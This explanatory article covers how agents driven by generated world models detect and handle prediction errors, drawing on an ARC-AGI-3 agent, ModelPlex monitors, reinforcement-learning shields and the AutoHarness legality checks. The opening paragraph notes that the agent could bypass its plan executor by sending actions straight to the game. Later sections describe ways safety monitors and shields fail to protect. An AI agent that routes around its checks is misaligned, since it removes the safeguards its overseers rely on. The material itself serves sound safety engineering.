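Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 agent had a plan executor that compared the predicted and real screens after each action, once any animation had finished. It stopped at the first difference and saved the details. The agent was instructed in its prompt to treat any mismatch as an error to fix before continuing, but it could bypass the executor by sending actions directly to the game. In Rodionov's later comparison of agents, the version with replay still had the executor among its files, but no prompt mentioned it, so those results don't show how much it helps.

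Suppose a player stands in column 0 of a corridor and the exit is in column 8. The plan is eight moves to the right. Column 3 contains a gray cell, which the program treats as floor.

| Step | Prediction | If the gray cell is a wall | If the gray cell is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column 1 | Column 1 | Column 1 |
| 2 | Column 2 | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| 3 | Column 3 | Column 2, so the agent stops | The attempt ends |
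| 4 to 8 | Columns 4 to 8 | Not carried out | Not possible |

When a wall blocks the agent's path, the check saves five useless moves. If a route around the wall takes 10 more actions, the agent finishes in 13 actions instead of 18. If people also need 13 actions, the level's score under the ARC-AGI-3 formula is 100 with the check and 52 without it.

With a trap, the mismatch appears at the same step, but too late to prevent the damage. In ARC-AGI-3 the agent can restart the level, which uses another action, whereas a robot that has driven off a ledge cannot start again.

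An agent can make an irreversible mistake even when the move goes as the program predicted. Suppose a Sokoban program wrongly lets the player pull boxes, so the agent plans to push a box into a corner and then pull it out. The push goes as predicted, and the mismatch appears only when the agent tries to pull the box, which is already stuck. The agent could have avoided this by first trying to pull a box in an open area.

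### Monitors derived from a proof

Preventing irreversible mistakes requires a check before the action. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such checks from a proof about a physical system and its controller. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most m liters and currently contains x. The controller sets the flow f, in liters per second, at least once every ε seconds. In the proved model, the controller may choose only flows with

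−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

The water then rises by at most m − x before the next decision, so it can't overflow. Take m = 10, x = 9.5 and ε = 1, which limits the flow to 0.5. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks whether the model allows the chosen action. It rejects a flow of 0.8, and a default action that the proof covers replaces it.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited difference between the model and reality. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.2, a choice of 0.4 could bring the water to 10.1 liters, so the monitor rejects it. A choice of 0.3 passes.
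- The model monitor checks the result. With a flow of 0.3, the tank should contain 9.8 liters after one second. If the sensor shows 9.9 and the monitor doesn't allow that much slack, the system switches to the safe action.

Simply watching for an overflow would be easier, but the alarm would come after the water had spilled.

A theorem prover derives the monitors' formulas from the model and proves that the model allows any step that satisfies them. The safety proof therefore applies to the real run as long as the checks pass. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proofs to the controller's executable code. Safety then depends on whether the model describes the physical environment faithfully, which the monitors check during use.

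ModelPlex needs a model with a proved safety property, a safe fallback action, and a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. Without that limit, the monitors still detect deviations when they take a measurement, but they can't guarantee that the fallback action will happen in time.

Such a limit is hard to justify for a generated game program, because a missing rule can turn a draw into a loss in one move, whereas a water level can be only slightly off. Suppose an exhaustive search proves that a strategy never loses in the tic-tac-toe program that lacks the diagonal (2,4,6). The proof applies to a real game as long as every step matches the program, but the first step that doesn't match may be the opponent's winning move.

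### Shields

A shield blocks actions that a model marks as unsafe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

Suppose the car moves three cells per step and can reduce its speed by one cell per step. If it brakes now, it moves two more cells, then one, then stops, so it needs three free cells ahead. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it moves three cells and then needs another three to stop, for a total of six. With five free cells, a shield must block "keep speed", even though the car would still be on the road after that step.

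To compute a shield, a program starts with the set of states that must never occur. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The shield then blocks all actions that could lead into the set. It can give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice.

The model behind a shield can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, points out that a shield gives no protection from a danger that the model marks as harmless. In the corridor, a shield computed from the faulty program would let the player walk into the trap. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a cautious model, which includes everything the real environment might do. For example, it could treat every type of cell the agent has never entered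 as a possible trap.

An overly cautious shield stops the agent from learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers data. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. More data narrows the range. The method estimates only the probabilities, so it needs a correct list of possible outcomes, which a generated program may not provide.

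A limit on the risk of each step can also allow a high total risk when the agent acts many times, because shields of this kind usually don't account for risks the agent has already taken. If the shield allows a 5% risk of an accident at each of 20 steps and the agent takes it every time, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

### Checking only whether a move is legal

A language model can also choose the moves itself, while generated code only rejects illegal ones. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of Flash's losses.

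For each game, Flash wrote one function that proposes a move and another, `is_legal_action`, that checks a move. During play, Flash suggests a move, and if the code rejects it, Flash gets a warning and tries again. In the Snorkel AI talk, co-author Carter Wendelken describes the check as a partial world model, because it predicts whether a move is valid but not what the move leads to. The check is easier to write than a full program, but a planner can't use it to look ahead.

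The researchers used 145 text games and removed the lists of available moves that some games display. They repaired the code with the same kind of tree search used for code world models, until every move in the training runs was legal. This took 14.5 rounds on average, though that figure corresponds to the 32 games they selected for full matches, not all 145. One small version of the board game Breakthrough needed 136 rounds. In ten new test runs of 1,000 steps for each of the 145 games, the code let through no illegal moves.

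Those test runs appear to have used moves proposed by the generated code. When Flash chose the moves, some were illegal in 7 of 16 one-player games, which contradicts the paper's claim that the code prevents all illegal moves. The lowest share of legal moves was 96.59%, in the fifteen puzzle. At that rate, about half of all 20-move runs would contain an illegal move. Lou and colleagues don't explain these failures. Flash may have tried kinds of moves that the code had never proposed, in which case training would not have tested the check on them.

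In 16 two-player games, Flash with the generated check won 56.3% of matches against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. Pro had no check and, as in the code world model experiments, got no retries after an illegal move. Some of Flash's wins may have been forfeits, so the result doesn't show that Flash chose better moves. Matches in which both models had the check would show whether Flash's lead came from forfeits or better moves.

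The main measure, the share of played moves that were legal, also covers only one kind of error. It counts illegal moves that the check let through but not legal moves that it wrongly refused. A tic-tac-toe check that accepted only the lowest-numbered empty square would score 100%, and a chess check that always refused castling could too.

Lou and colleagues describe repairs for two cases, both involving illegal moves. If the check accepted an illegal move, both the check and the function that proposed the move needed repair. If the check rejected it, only the function that proposed it did. They give no rule for repairs when the check refused a legal move, and they don't report how many legal moves it refused.

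They could have measured these refusals in at least some games with the lists of available moves that they removed. A tester would give the check every move on the list and count how many it refuses. In the opening position of chess, it should accept all 20 legal moves. Positions where castling or another special move is legal need separate tests, because they may be rare in ordinary runs.

### What to do after a mismatch

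The right response depends on the error and on whether the agent can safely wait.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| An opponent or a die does something unexpected that the program allows | Replan. The program has made no error. |
| The difference can't affect the planner's choices | Record it and continue |
| The program is wrong and the task can wait | Repair the program, retest it, then replan |
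| The program is wrong and the task can't wait | Take a fallback action whose safety doesn't depend on the faulty part |
| The next action is irreversible, no fallback is safe, or repairs keep failing | Hand over to a person |

If the agent replans without repairing the program, it can repeat the mistake. In the corridor with the wall, the program still treats column 3 as floor, so the planner will probably choose the same move again. If there is no time for a full repair, the agent should at least rule out that action in that state.

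It can be hard to tell which differences are harmless. A moving progress bar may be decoration or may show how many actions are left. In Rodionov's later agent, a program could overwrite parts of its predicted screen that it couldn't otherwise explain. The replay check reported each overwrite as a warning, so the unexplained details stayed visible but didn't stop work.

A fallback must be ready before it is needed. For example, a car can brake and a drone can land. A game-playing system might let a language model choose from the legal moves that the real game lists, which prevents forfeits from illegal moves but doesn't prevent bad moves. The system can also hand over to a person, but only if it can wait safely for an answer.

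Agents also need a limit on failed repairs. Rodionov suspects that they sometimes commit to a wrong explanation and keep refining it. In one discarded run, an agent spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. In a later version, if an attempt failed and the agent had spent more than 50 further actions on the level, a prompt told it to look for overlooked evidence, form a new hypothesis and state a different plan.

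For each mismatch, the log should contain:

- the versions of the program and of the real task
- every action and observation since the start, including chance results
- the program's state before the action, the action, the prediction and the real result
- the legal actions according to the program and, if available, the real task
- the rest of the plan, and what the agent did next

The full history matters because the program's state may have been wrong before the first visible difference. It also allows an exact replay, so each mismatch can become a permanent test. Rodionov's replay check did this by rerunning every recorded attempt, including the failed ones.

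Successful predictions belong in the log too, since five mismatches mean something different in 100 actions than in 100,000.

### When the rules change

The rules of a real task may change after the program has passed its tests, for example when a game gets an update or a company changes its refund policy. The program then makes wrong predictions in use, even though it still matches every old recording.

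When the program makes a wrong prediction, the task's rules may have changed, or the program may have lacked a rule all along. A tester can check which by repeating an old recorded sequence of actions in the real task. If the task is deterministic and the sequence now gives a different result from the same start, the task's rules have changed. If the result is the same, the program probably lacks a rule or a hidden variable that the old recordings didn't reveal.

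When the task changes, the tester should update the written rules, mark each recording with its version of the task, and retire any tests that are no longer correct. The tester should then check the new program on fresh test games, as after any repair.

Prediction checks can be slow to reveal a change that rarely takes effect, and they may never reveal one that only adds a legal move. So testers should also watch for announced changes and, where it is safe, occasionally try actions that the program forbids.

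Research offers little guidance on what to do when the rules change. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, and the 2025 review lists guarantees in a changing world as an open problem. Wendelken expects a world model to adapt better than a fixed strategy, because an agent can use the model to explore the new situation, but says no results support this.
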